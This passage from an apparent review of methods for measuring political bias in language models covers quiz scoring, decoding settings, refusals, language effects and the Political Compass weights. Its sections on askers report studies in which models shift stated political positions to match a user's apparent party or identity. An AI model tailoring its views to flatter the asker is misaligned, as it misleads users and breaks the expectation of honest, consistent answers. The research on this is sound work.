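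The study also found a problem with testing at temperature zero. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%. At temperature zero it agrees every time, so its answer looks stable. But a trivial change to the prompt might reverse the two probabilities and make the model disagree every time, while a score computed from the probabilities would barely change. The researchers found this effect mainly in the Qwen models and much less in Gemma. Röttger and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature zero, so some of the contradictions they counted may come from near-ties.

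Answer order can distort scores too. With the answers in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score zero on the economic axis but more than four points from the centre on the social axis. The researchers cancelled out this effect by reversing the answers and the labels in a balanced way. Random answers score near the centre, which is part of why Rozado argues that a preference for certain options is unlikely to explain his results. But a model that always picks the first option isn't answering at random, and its score can be far from the centre.

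After this averaging, the larger models still came out left and libertarian. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, for instance, scored -2.73 on the economic axis. To test how consistent the lean was, the researchers counted how many of each model's most probable answers to economic statements leaned left, which half would do by chance. The share rose with model size in both families, reaching 71% for the largest Gemma model and 67% for the largest Qwen model.

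The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost four statements in five. Its economic answers split evenly between left and right, as expected from random answering. A model can therefore score near the centre by responding to the answer format and ignoring the content of the statements.

### Writing an answer before choosing one

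People who use chatbots usually see an explanation rather than just a label. The same researchers therefore had the models write a reply in English first, then asked which of the four answers matched it best. The Qwen models did this with and without their thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before replying. Negative numbers in the table show moves to the left or towards libertarian.

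| Change in procedure | Economic axis | Social axis | Prompts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| From choosing directly to writing a reply first | -0.65 | -0.72 | 12 matched prompts per model |
| From choosing directly to thinking, then writing | -1.91 | -1.54 | 12 matched prompts per model |
| From writing without thinking to writing with it (Qwen) | -0.33 | -0.20 | Many more matched prompts |

The figures in the first row are uncertain, and the true change could be zero once differences between models are taken into account. The shift with thinking was clearer, but it also comes from only 12 matched prompts per model. The comparison within Qwen has much better data and shows a modest move to the left. The social change varied between models and went the other way in one of them. Thinking mode also used different temperature settings, so the reasoning may not have caused the whole difference.

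Thinking made the scores more consistent, typically cutting the area over which a model's scores spread on the chart by about half. The average also moved, so the researchers warn against reading the tighter cluster as a more precise measurement of the same position.

These results complicate the idea that fixed answer choices cause the left lean. Röttger and colleagues found that free text moved economic answers to the right, whereas writing before choosing an answer moved these newer models to the left or not at all. The studies used different models and writing tasks, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the answer format affects scores, but not in one predictable direction.

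A similar problem affects academic surveys. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to four small open models. He compared each model's answers with the average answers of people in several countries, using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model justified each answer first and the software sampled its tokens at random, its distance from the US public was 0.022, which is within the range between Western countries. When the software always picked the most probable token, the same model's distance on the same questions was 0.188, well over twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

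### Decoding settings and further training

Temperature is one of several decoding settings, which control how software turns a model's probabilities into text. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* compares the effects of decoding settings, prompts and further training. The researchers used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ten paraphrases from Röttger and colleagues. They varied temperature, the number of tokens the software considers, and the number of beams, which are alternative versions of the text that the software develops in parallel.

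Temperature and the number of candidate tokens made no detectable difference, but the number of beams affected some models. The paraphrases changed the economic score of all four models, but in a simple comparison they clearly changed the social score of only one. They also changed most scores on 8Values, so the sensitivity to wording is not limited to the Political Compass.

The temperature result may be weak evidence about normal use. Two of the models had identical average 8Values scores at both temperatures, which suggests that the software always chose the most probable text. If so, changing the temperature would have had no effect.

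The more surprising result came from fine-tuning each model on eight collections of text, four political and four neutral. The political ones included news articles and questions and answers, while the neutral ones included film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The experiment covered 2,693 completed Political Compass tests.

Training on neutral text changed the models' scores about as often as training on political text. Across four models, four tasks and two axes, the score differed significantly from the original model's in 26 of 32 comparisons after neutral training and in 24 of 32 after political training. Mistral's economic score moved by 4.3 points after training on summaries of scientific papers and by 2.4 after training on summaries of political news. Gemma's economic score, however, barely changed after training on film reviews and moved by 1.5 points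 after training on political news articles.

The researchers argue that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so a test that shows such a change in a model may not be measuring political bias. They did not test people, but the premise is plausible. Alternatively, training on any narrow task may change how readily a model agrees with statements or chooses the "strongly" options, which would shift its political score under the scoring rule. Either way, a shift in a model's score after an update is weak evidence that the developer changed the model's politics.

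These findings are consistent with Rozado's, who moved models left and right by training them on political text. The factor analysis shows that other training can also move a score.

### Refusals as missing answers

When a model refuses to answer some quiz items, its score depends on how the researcher treats the refusals. If the researcher leaves them out, the score reflects only the topics the model answered. A model that declines statements about abortion and immigration but answers those about tax and welfare is then scored only on economics. Counting refusals as neutral makes a model that avoids politics look moderate. Random answers also tend to pull the score towards the centre.

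Repeating the question until the model answers gives rare behaviour a large weight. If a model answers an item only 10% of the time, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The completed quiz then contains an answer the model usually does not give. Rozado's retries could have affected the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Instant in particular, since both gave unusable replies about a third of the time.

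Reading only the probabilities of the permitted answers hides refusals. If a model would decline 98% of the time, disagree 1.5% of the time and agree 0.5% of the time, this method rescales the last two figures and reports 75% disagreement. That may accurately describe the model's rare answers, but it doesn't show how rare they are.

A neutral option does not solve the problem either. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that people's middle answers are often ambiguous, and conclude that a middle option is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer. When Qwen chose the neutral answer for 82% of items in Bućan and colleagues' 2026 test, for example, it could have been expressing a moderate view or avoiding the question.

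Wachter and colleagues instead estimate avoidance and political lean in separate stages. They wrote 105 statements on US economic and social issues, had eight experts and peers review them, and asked models how much they agreed with each one. The models answered in free text, and another language model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer".

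The first stage uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing. It estimates the probability that a model avoids a given statement:

P(avoid) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. Each statement has its own β and α. β is the level of θ at which a model avoids the statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid politics from those that don't. With α = 1, a model whose θ is two units above β avoids the statement 88% of the time. With α = 2, it avoids the statement 98% of the time.

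The second stage uses only the replies that took a position and places each model on a left-right scale. It gives statements different weights and does not assume that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is the same size for every statement. To calibrate the scale, the researchers fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model.

Wachter and colleagues report that the original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its replies, and the original Llama model in 55.02%. The left-wing and right-wing versions of these models did so in 0.42% to 12.56% of replies. When the original models did take a position, they scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

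The evidence that GPT-3.5 avoids taking positions is stronger than the evidence that its positions are balanced. A score between those of two deliberately partisan models could still be well to the left or right of the US public. GPT-3.5 was also not pressed to choose an answer, and the estimate of its leaning rests on the roughly 820 of its 11,025 replies, about one in 13, that took a position. The researchers call the work a pilot study, and its two base models are old or very small. Still, the study separates how often a model takes a position from which way it leans, while a single quiz score combines the two.

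## The view that answers depend on who asks and in which language

Quiz prompts do not usually describe the person asking, but some researchers think that models still respond to cues about that person, and that a score therefore partly reflects the kind of asker the prompt suggests. Language models often show sycophancy, a tendency to adapt their answers to the user's apparent views. Training may encourage this, because the people who rate a model's replies tend to prefer agreement. If sycophancy affects quiz answers, a left-leaning score may reflect how a model answers a researcher, and another user might get different answers to the same questions.

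In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether answers depend on who asks by changing a single sentence about the asker and keeping the questions the same.

### One sentence about the asker

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used all 62 Political Compass statements, 25 items from the Pew typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of US adults. They knew how supporters of each party had answered the survey questions. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

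When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their average Political Compass scores, on a simplified scale from -2 to +2, ranged from -1.23 to -0.42. On the Pew typology items, scored from -1 to +1, their averages ranged from -0.70 to -0.18. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

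"Closer" here means a smaller Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to turn one set into another. Suppose a question offers "more", "the same" or "less" spending, and Democrats split 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that answers "more" is 0.4 steps from the Democrats, because 20% of them are one step away and 10% are two steps away. If Republicans split 20%, 30% and 50%, the same answer is 1.3 steps from them, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. An answer of "the same" would be 0.8 steps from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so it would count as closer to the Republicans. The percentages therefore measure how often a model is closer to each party's supporters, but not how much closer.

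Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions with the largest party gaps, adding a sentence about the asker before each question. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another described the asker as a progressive Democrat, and a third as a university researcher studying how language models answer surveys.

| Asker named in the prompt | Survey questions on which the six models were closer to Democrats |
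|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of each model's result with no asker named |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

When a conservative Republican asked, all six models gave answers resembling those of Republicans on most of the questions. Five of them also crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass. DeepSeek-R1, for example, moved from -1.26 to +0.73. GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving only from -1.12 to -0.50.

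This change is unlikely to be noise, because when Törnberg and Schimmel ran the survey questions three more times and once at temperature zero, the conservative sentence had almost the same average effect each time. A single sentence can therefore reverse a model's measured political lean, although the left lean without that sentence is just as repeatable.

### The asker that models expect

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a prompt with no stated asker is not neutral either, because the model infers one from the format. On the 30 most partisan survey questions, they asked each model to identify the answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. With no asker stated, the models picked the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The share for the Democratic answer rose to 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat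 and fell to 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican.

When the researchers asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the 353 usable replies mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. Most cited the multiple-choice format as the reason. This could explain why adding a university researcher to the prompt changed so little, since the models may already have been tailoring their answers to one.

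The same descriptions also pose a problem for the argument, because the models rated the likely asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). This is almost exactly the midpoint of 4, though Törnberg and Schimmel call it slightly left of centre. A nearly centrist rating does not obviously explain why, three times out of four, the models chose the Democratic answer as the one the pollster wanted. The models may have given their own preferred answer and attributed it to the asker. The test cannot exclude this, because each reply contained both answers. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

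Three other askers had no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a postal survey. On the 30 questions, the average distance from Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by +0.035 for the ordinary American, -0.008 for the student and +0.032 for the retiree, compared with +0.469 for a conservative Republican. A retiree would get much the same answers as an academic, so the left lean isn't a special response to academics.

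*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports a similar result for ChatGPT. The 2025 study put statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT's answers without these statements most resembled its answers to left-leaning users. This would happen if ChatGPT treated an unknown user as left-leaning, but also if it leaned left by default. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that anyone could easily write a truly neutral prompt, and they do not claim that the lean would disappear under one.

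### Why conservative askers move the score further

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one (0.081 against 0.010 on the distance scale). The conservative shift was larger in all six models. The ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is so close to zero. In another of their calculations the ratio is about 13, and when they averaged four runs, the leftward shift disappeared.

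The distance measure may also hide some movement to the left. Suppose Democrats split 50%, 40% and 10% between "more", "the same" and "less". The answers "more" and "the same" are then both 0.6 steps from the Democrats, so a model that switches from "the same" to "more" has moved left without getting any closer to them. In the simple count of questions, the progressive sentence did raise the Democratic share, by 10 to 17 points, while the conservative sentence lowered it by 28 to 62.

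A ceiling explains at least part of that gap, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of the questions can rise by at most 25 points but fall by 75. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leftward shift ran into this limit, but they mainly want to rule out another explanation, that training has made models resist conservative users. Their evidence is that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that models with fixed convictions would have moved less.

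This correlation is weak evidence because the shift is calculated as the final position minus the starting one. A model that starts further left will therefore tend to show a larger shift, even if final positions are unrelated to starting ones. If the two were unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. With only six models, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from roughly -0.03 to 0.98.

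Models do not move more easily to the right in every experiment. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They varied politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and the assumptions built into a question. Wording from the left, the side towards which liberal users also pulled the models, moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.23 for wording from the right. These figures measure the effect of a question's wording and not of who asks it, but they show that the models still had room to move left on that scale.

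### Adapting to the asker or playing a part

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could also treat it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. In that case the experiment would show that models can play a role, which few people doubt.

Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no such instruction, and they again cite the correlation of 0.80. They also concede that following an implied instruction almost certainly contributes to the effect. Their first reply does not settle the dispute, because it concerns a prompt without the disputed sentence. Two other versions of the experiment provide a better answer. They introduced the asker as a researcher who studies policy attitudes, either at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or at the progressive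 Center for American Progress. That introduction gives the model no role to act out, but it still produced the same lopsided pattern, with smaller shifts.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more directly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. The prompt described the user as a member of one of the nine groups in Pew's 2021 typology. Three language models, two of which were also among the 13, rated the comments from -10 (left) to +10 (right). All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left.

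Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political role to play. The role explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the comments' political positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's details shifted those positions. Playing a role and adapting to a user therefore appear to be largely separate effects. The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because the ratings correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 replies.

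The models whose answers shifted most when the prompt described the user's identity tended to shift least when it stated the user's opinion, and Kimi K2.5's answers even shifted away from that opinion. A test that uses only one kind of cue can therefore make a model look much more consistent than it is.

### Personas and the share of variance

Bućan and colleagues also tested deliberate role-play in their 2026 experiment, whose unprompted scores appeared earlier. They wrote 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words, ranging from moderate to extreme, and placed each in the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts ahead of a conversation. Seven models answered each of 70 quiz items ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

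Bućan and colleagues report that the persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% on the axis from tradition to progress, while differences between models accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. This looks like the opposite of Sakhawat and colleagues' result, in which the model accounted for more than 90% of the variance on nearly every axis and the opening line for less than 2%.

The two results are compatible because Sakhawat and colleagues changed only a mild opening line, whereas Bućan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the persona. For example, scores might vary across models with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. Differences between models would then account for 96% of the variance if opening lines added a standard deviation of 1 point, but only 4% if personas added a standard deviation of 25 points.

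Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the share for personas is large partly because they designed the personas to cover the political range. They consider the small share for models more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas would have raised it. That is fair, but the percentages still don't show how much users' ordinary prompts would move a model, since a 200-word instruction to be a hardline authoritarian is far stronger than anything most users write.

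The experiment also helps to explain the uneven shifts in Törnberg and Schimmel's study. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved models an average of 52 points from their starting positions, and the left-wing one moved them 38. Yet the left-wing persona brought the models closer to its extreme, 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-wing one. Six of the seven models had started on the economic left, so they had further to move to the right. Bućan and colleagues warn that researchers who report only the distance moved can mistake this effect of starting position for a greater tendency to follow right-wing prompts.

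### Users who reveal their views in conversation

Because few people open a conversation by stating their party, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote user profiles that combined political ideology with race, gender, age and education. On the five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The other characteristics had little effect, even though they correlate with political ideology.

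*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to normal use. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their views on a topic through small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The models could reply freely. Two language models classified each reply and scored any position it took.

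On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers, averaging 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. With no information about the user, it averaged 6.8. The shifts, about 1.6 points up for liberal users and 2 points down for conservative ones, are far smaller than an eightfold difference.

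The other models mostly declined to take sides, but not equally for all users. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 declined 85% of the time. When it answered, it averaged 4.1 for strongly liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones. A forced-choice quiz would not show this difference in which users get an answer.

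The answers also depended on the topic. All six models adapted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user, so they were able to adapt even though they did so less on abortion. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user. The view that answers depend on the asker therefore fits contested questions much better than settled ones, and a quiz may contain both.

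### The language of the quiz

The language of a prompt is another cue about the asker, since a question in Turkish probably comes from a Turkish speaker. A Turkish prompt may also lead the model to draw more on what it learned from Turkish texts. Language was among the stronger influences in the test of 300 prompts per model described earlier.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test. Each model answered every statement four times in each language, in separate conversations. The table gives the average economic score followed by the social score.

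| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.7, -3.9 | -3.5, -3.2 | -0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | -5.7, -5.3 | -5.7, -6.7 | -6.6, -7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.7, -6.1 | -5.8, -6.7 | -7.4, -6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -6.3, -6.0 | -6.3, -6.4 | -6.0, -6.7 |
| Mistral Large | -4.9, -5.3 | -6.6, -6.6 | -6.2, -7.4 |

Every model stayed on the economic left in every language, and GPT-3.5 in French was the only case outside the libertarian half. The effect of language differed between models. French moved GPT-3.5 almost five points to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left, while Qwen barely changed.

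The order of the models was less stable than the overall result. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five reversed order between English and Spanish or French, depending on the axis and language. Qwen was the furthest left on economics in English but the second closest to the centre in French. Some reversals mean little because the scores were nearly equal in English. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for instance, were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis.

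These differences could come from the models or from the translations. A French statement may be slightly stronger than the English original, or use a word with different political associations, and a model could respond to that change. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 Spanish statements and flagged ten whose meaning had changed in translation. Excluding those ten did not reverse any of the Spanish shifts that had persisted when they varied the mix of statements.

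They also had the translation program DeepL translate the English version into Spanish and French. Of the 13 shifts between languages that had held up with the official versions, 12 also held up with the DeepL versions. This is good evidence that the official translations did not cause the whole pattern.

Rewording the statements had a larger effect. The researchers translated each version into German and back, which changed most of the statements but roughly preserved their meaning. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish then disappeared. Four of the five models moved clearly to the left on economics in Spanish, while only Mistral Large had done so with the official wording. On another quiz, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, scores also differed between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

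No such check can fully separate the model's effect from the translation's, because asking a question in French requires choosing French words. When two translations agree, an error in either one is less likely to be the cause, but both could share a shift in meaning that is hard to avoid in that language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to language and questionnaire version together, and do not claim that a model has different politics in French.

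The language of the question does not always matter much. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting advice applications and found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. The results may have been steadier because the questions concerned specific policies, or because the researchers had first excluded models that failed their robustness checks.

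The effect can be much larger when speakers of two languages are on opposite sides of a dispute. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models about seven such disputes in the languages of both sides. In 36.7% of cases, the model's position reversed with the language. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. The researchers suspect that texts in each language mostly favour its speakers' side, but a model that adapted to the asker's likely nationality would produce the same reversal. The study also used machine translation, so some of the reversals could come from changes in meaning.

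## How a quiz turns answers into a position

How far a changed answer moves a model's score depends on the quiz's scoring rule. Most quizzes assign points to each answer and add them up, so a few changed answers can move a model across the centre if those items have large weights. The Political Compass is the best example because researchers have worked out its rule in detail, although the website keeps it secret. According to the encyclopedia article *The Political Compass*, the site's FAQ says its makers "have a strict policy against releasing this information".

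### Recovering the rule from 372 answer sheets

The reconstruction in *Navigating the digital spectrum* assumes that each score is a simple sum:

score = baseline + points for the answer to item 1 + … + points for the answer to item 62

The quiz has 62 items with four possible answers each, so there are 248 point values to find on each axis. The researchers filled in 372 answer sheets at random, submitted them to the website and recorded the two scores each received. They used linear regression on 322 of the sheets to find the point values that best reproduced the recorded scores, then used the fitted formula to predict the scores of the other 50.

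The formula's typical error was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social axis, on scales 20 points wide. Rounding scores to two decimal places alone produces an error of about 0.003, so the formula is practically exact. This also confirms that the score is a plain sum, in which the value of agreeing with one statement does not depend on the answers to the others.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
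|---|---|---|
| Items that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average distance between the two extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Smallest and largest distance | 0.75 and 1.38 | 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Items on which agreeing moves the score one way and the other | 9 and 9 | 31 and 12 |
| Standard deviation of scores from random answers | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Each item counts on only one axis, with 18 on the economic axis and 43 on the social axis. Both axes run from -10 to +10, so each economic item has more than twice the weight of a social item.

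One item, which states that a genuine free market needs limits on the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies, affects neither score. The researchers checked this on the website, where the scores stayed the same whichever answer they chose. All the other items count, including the one on astrology. When Törnberg and Schimmel scored the test with their own simplified method, they left out six statements as non-political, but at least five of those must affect the official score.

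Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social items. The two versions differ on only two items. The older one gives the statement on multinationals a social weight and treats another item as social that the newer one treats as economic.

### How far two answers can move a model

Suppose a model scores -1.5 on the economic axis, then switches from the most left-wing answer to the most right-wing one on two economic items of average weight. Its score rises by 2 × 1.11, or about 2.2 points, to +0.7. The model is now right of centre, although its other 60 answers have not changed. The same switch would move the model exactly to the centre if the two items were the lightest on the axis, and to about +1.3 if they were the heaviest.

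The same change on two average social items would move the social score by only 0.9 points. Five such items would have to change to move the score by more than two points.

Switches from one extreme to the other are probably uncommon, and a switch between the two mild answers moves the score less. Still, changing very few answers can move a small score on the economic axis past the centre. For instance, Grok 4's average of -0.44 in Sakhawat and colleagues' test is less than half the distance between the extreme answers to one average item. A score of -5 is much less likely to cross the centre, because about five average items would have to switch from one extreme to the other.

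### Scores from answers that ignore the statements

A respondent who picks answers at random will score (0, 0) on average, but a single random sheet can score far from the centre. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, about six in ten random sheets would score more than one point from the economic centre, and about one in six would score more than two points to the left. Averaging ten sheets reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6 points. Chance could therefore explain a mild lean in one run of an erratic model, but not the average of -3.69 that Rozado found across ten runs of each of 24 models.

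A respondent who always picks the first answer on the list gets a very different result. On the Political Compass that answer is "strongly disagree", and *Navigating the digital spectrum* gives the resulting score as (0.0, +4.36), which is authoritarian. The size of the social score is plausible, but the sign looks wrong, because Törnberg and Schimmel's coding usually treats agreement as the authoritarian answer on the social axis. Results in *Navigating the digital spectrum* also suggest the sign is wrong. The introduction that asked models to accept each statement's premise appeared to make them readier to agree, and it moved all of them towards the authoritarian side when they wrote a reply first. Constant strong disagreement should therefore give a social score of about -4.36, which is libertarian, and constant strong agreement about +4.36.

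The item counts support this. If strong disagreement moves 31 social items to their libertarian end and 12 to their authoritarian end, and each end is about 0.235 points from the middle, the total is (12 − 31) × 0.235, or about -4.5. On the economic axis, the nine items in each direction cancel out. Whichever sign is right, a preference for the first answer, which has no political content, produces a strong social score. Reversing the order of the answers would reverse the score's sign.

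Rozado's point that random answers score near the centre therefore does not rule out a position preference as a cause of his results. His conclusion still holds for the Political Compass's economic axis, where always choosing the first answer also scores zero, but it is less certain for the social axis. His better argument is that he used eleven quizzes, which he presumes list their answers in different orders, so a position preference would not push every score in the same direction.

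The order of the answer options can have a large effect on small models' answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples from a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers to survey questions differed by about 0.20 between the two orders. If every answer on the Political Compass moved that far towards agreement, the social score would rise by about 0.20 × 0.47 × (31 − 12), or 1.8 points, and the economic score would hardly change.

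Averaging over both answer orders removes most of this effect. The original GPT model in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* still scored firmly in the left-libertarian quadrant after this averaging.

### Agreement and the balance of statements

Reversing the answer list doesn't correct for acquiescence, because a model that agrees with everything will choose "agree" wherever it appears in the list. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people. How much it distorts a score depends on whether the quiz has equal numbers of statements from each side.

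The Political Compass is balanced on economic questions but lopsided on social ones. If a respondent strongly agrees with a random tenth of the statements out of habit and their other answers balance out, their expected economic score is zero, but their expected social score is a tenth of 4.36, or about 0.4 points towards authoritarian.

Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar imbalance when they coded the statements by hand. They counted 36 right-coded statements and 20 left-coded ones. On the social axis, 25 were right-coded and 10 left-coded. On the economic axis, the counts were 11 and 10, close to the even split in the official weights. They calculate that even a neutral or mildly acquiescent respondent would score about +0.26 on their scale from -2 to +2.

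This overstates the problem for neutral respondents. Someone who chose plain "agree" for all 62 statements would score (36 − 20) / 62 = 0.26, but someone who agreed and disagreed equally often, regardless of the statement, would score zero on average.

Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the imbalance strengthens the evidence for a left lean, because models score on the left even though a tendency to agree shifts scores to the right. This argument works only if models tend to agree. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven models they tested chose the two "disagree" answers slightly more often than the two "agree" answers. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), less accurate models tended to have higher bias scores, which may partly reflect a preference for the answer "no". A tendency to disagree would push a model towards the libertarian side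 of the Political Compass.

More frequent disagreement does not prove a habit of disagreeing, since a respondent with libertarian views would also reject most of the social statements. Either could produce the same social score. Rozado's 24 models averaged -4.19 on the social axis, almost exactly the score for strongly disagreeing with everything. But they also averaged -3.69 on the economic axis, where blanket disagreement scores zero, so it cannot explain the whole result. The economic lean is therefore much less vulnerable to this kind of error than the libertarian one.

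Reversing the statements is the best way to check whether a habit of agreeing or disagreeing explains a model's score on the social axis. When the laboratory Unslop.run reversed them in 2026, 15 of the 16 models it tested stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, so such a habit is unlikely to explain those 15 models' scores.

### What a score near zero can mean

Each scored item on the Political Compass has two answers that count towards one side of the axis, two that count towards the other, and none worth zero. Even a moderate respondent therefore reaches the centre only when left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, which can happen with very different sets of answers. On a quiz with a neutral option, a respondent can also reach the centre by choosing that option throughout.

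| Source of the central score | Individual answers | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate views | Mostly mild, on both sides | The answers stay the same when the prompt changes |
| Strong views that cancel out | Mostly strong, on both sides | The answers stay the same when the prompt changes |
| Noise | No consistent direction | The answers change from prompt to prompt |
| A preference for one position on the list | Determined by the order of the options | The answers reverse when the list does |
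| Neutral replies | Mostly neutral, where the quiz allows it | A count of neutral replies |
| Missing answers | Blank, or filled in by the researcher | A count of refusals and blanks |

Rozado thinks his base models scored near the center because their answers cancelled out, whereas he had trained DepolarizingGPT to be moderate. A position on the chart cannot show this difference, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports two measures that can help. One is the share of a model's answers that are strong, and the other is the share that point in a chosen direction, such as left. Random answering gives 50% on both.

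The researchers also told models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model's share of strong answers then fell from 61% to 21% on economic items and from 57% to 26% on social ones. The left-leaning share of its economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the libertarian share of its social answers barely changed. The model mostly gave milder answers on the same side, which someone looking only at the chart might mistake for a change of political direction.

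The two measures cannot distinguish firm but mixed views from random answers. A person with nine strong left-wing and nine strong right-wing economic opinions would give 100% strong answers, with 50% pointing left, and a model that chose at random between the two extremes would score about the same. Telling them apart requires repeating the questions, because only the person would answer each one the same way every time.

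The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model moved to -7.42 on the economic axis when told to be a Marxist and to +6.94 when told to support laissez-faire economics. The smallest Gemma model stayed near the centre whatever role the prompt gave it, which is good evidence that its central score came from a failure to respond to the statements rather than from balanced views.

### Neutral and missing answers

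8Values and SapplyValues let respondents answer "neutral". In the published code of LeftValues, a 72-question quiz based on 8Values, a neutral answer is worth 0, "disagree" is worth -0.5 and "strongly disagree" is worth -1, and the quiz uses these numbers to raise or lower the scores for each item. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* explains that 8Values reports its results as pairs that add up to 100%, so 86% for equality means 14% for markets. If 8Values treats neutral answers the same way as LeftValues, someone who picks "neutral" throughout will score 50% on every axis. SapplyValues uses the 8Values interface, so the same respondent would probably score zero there.

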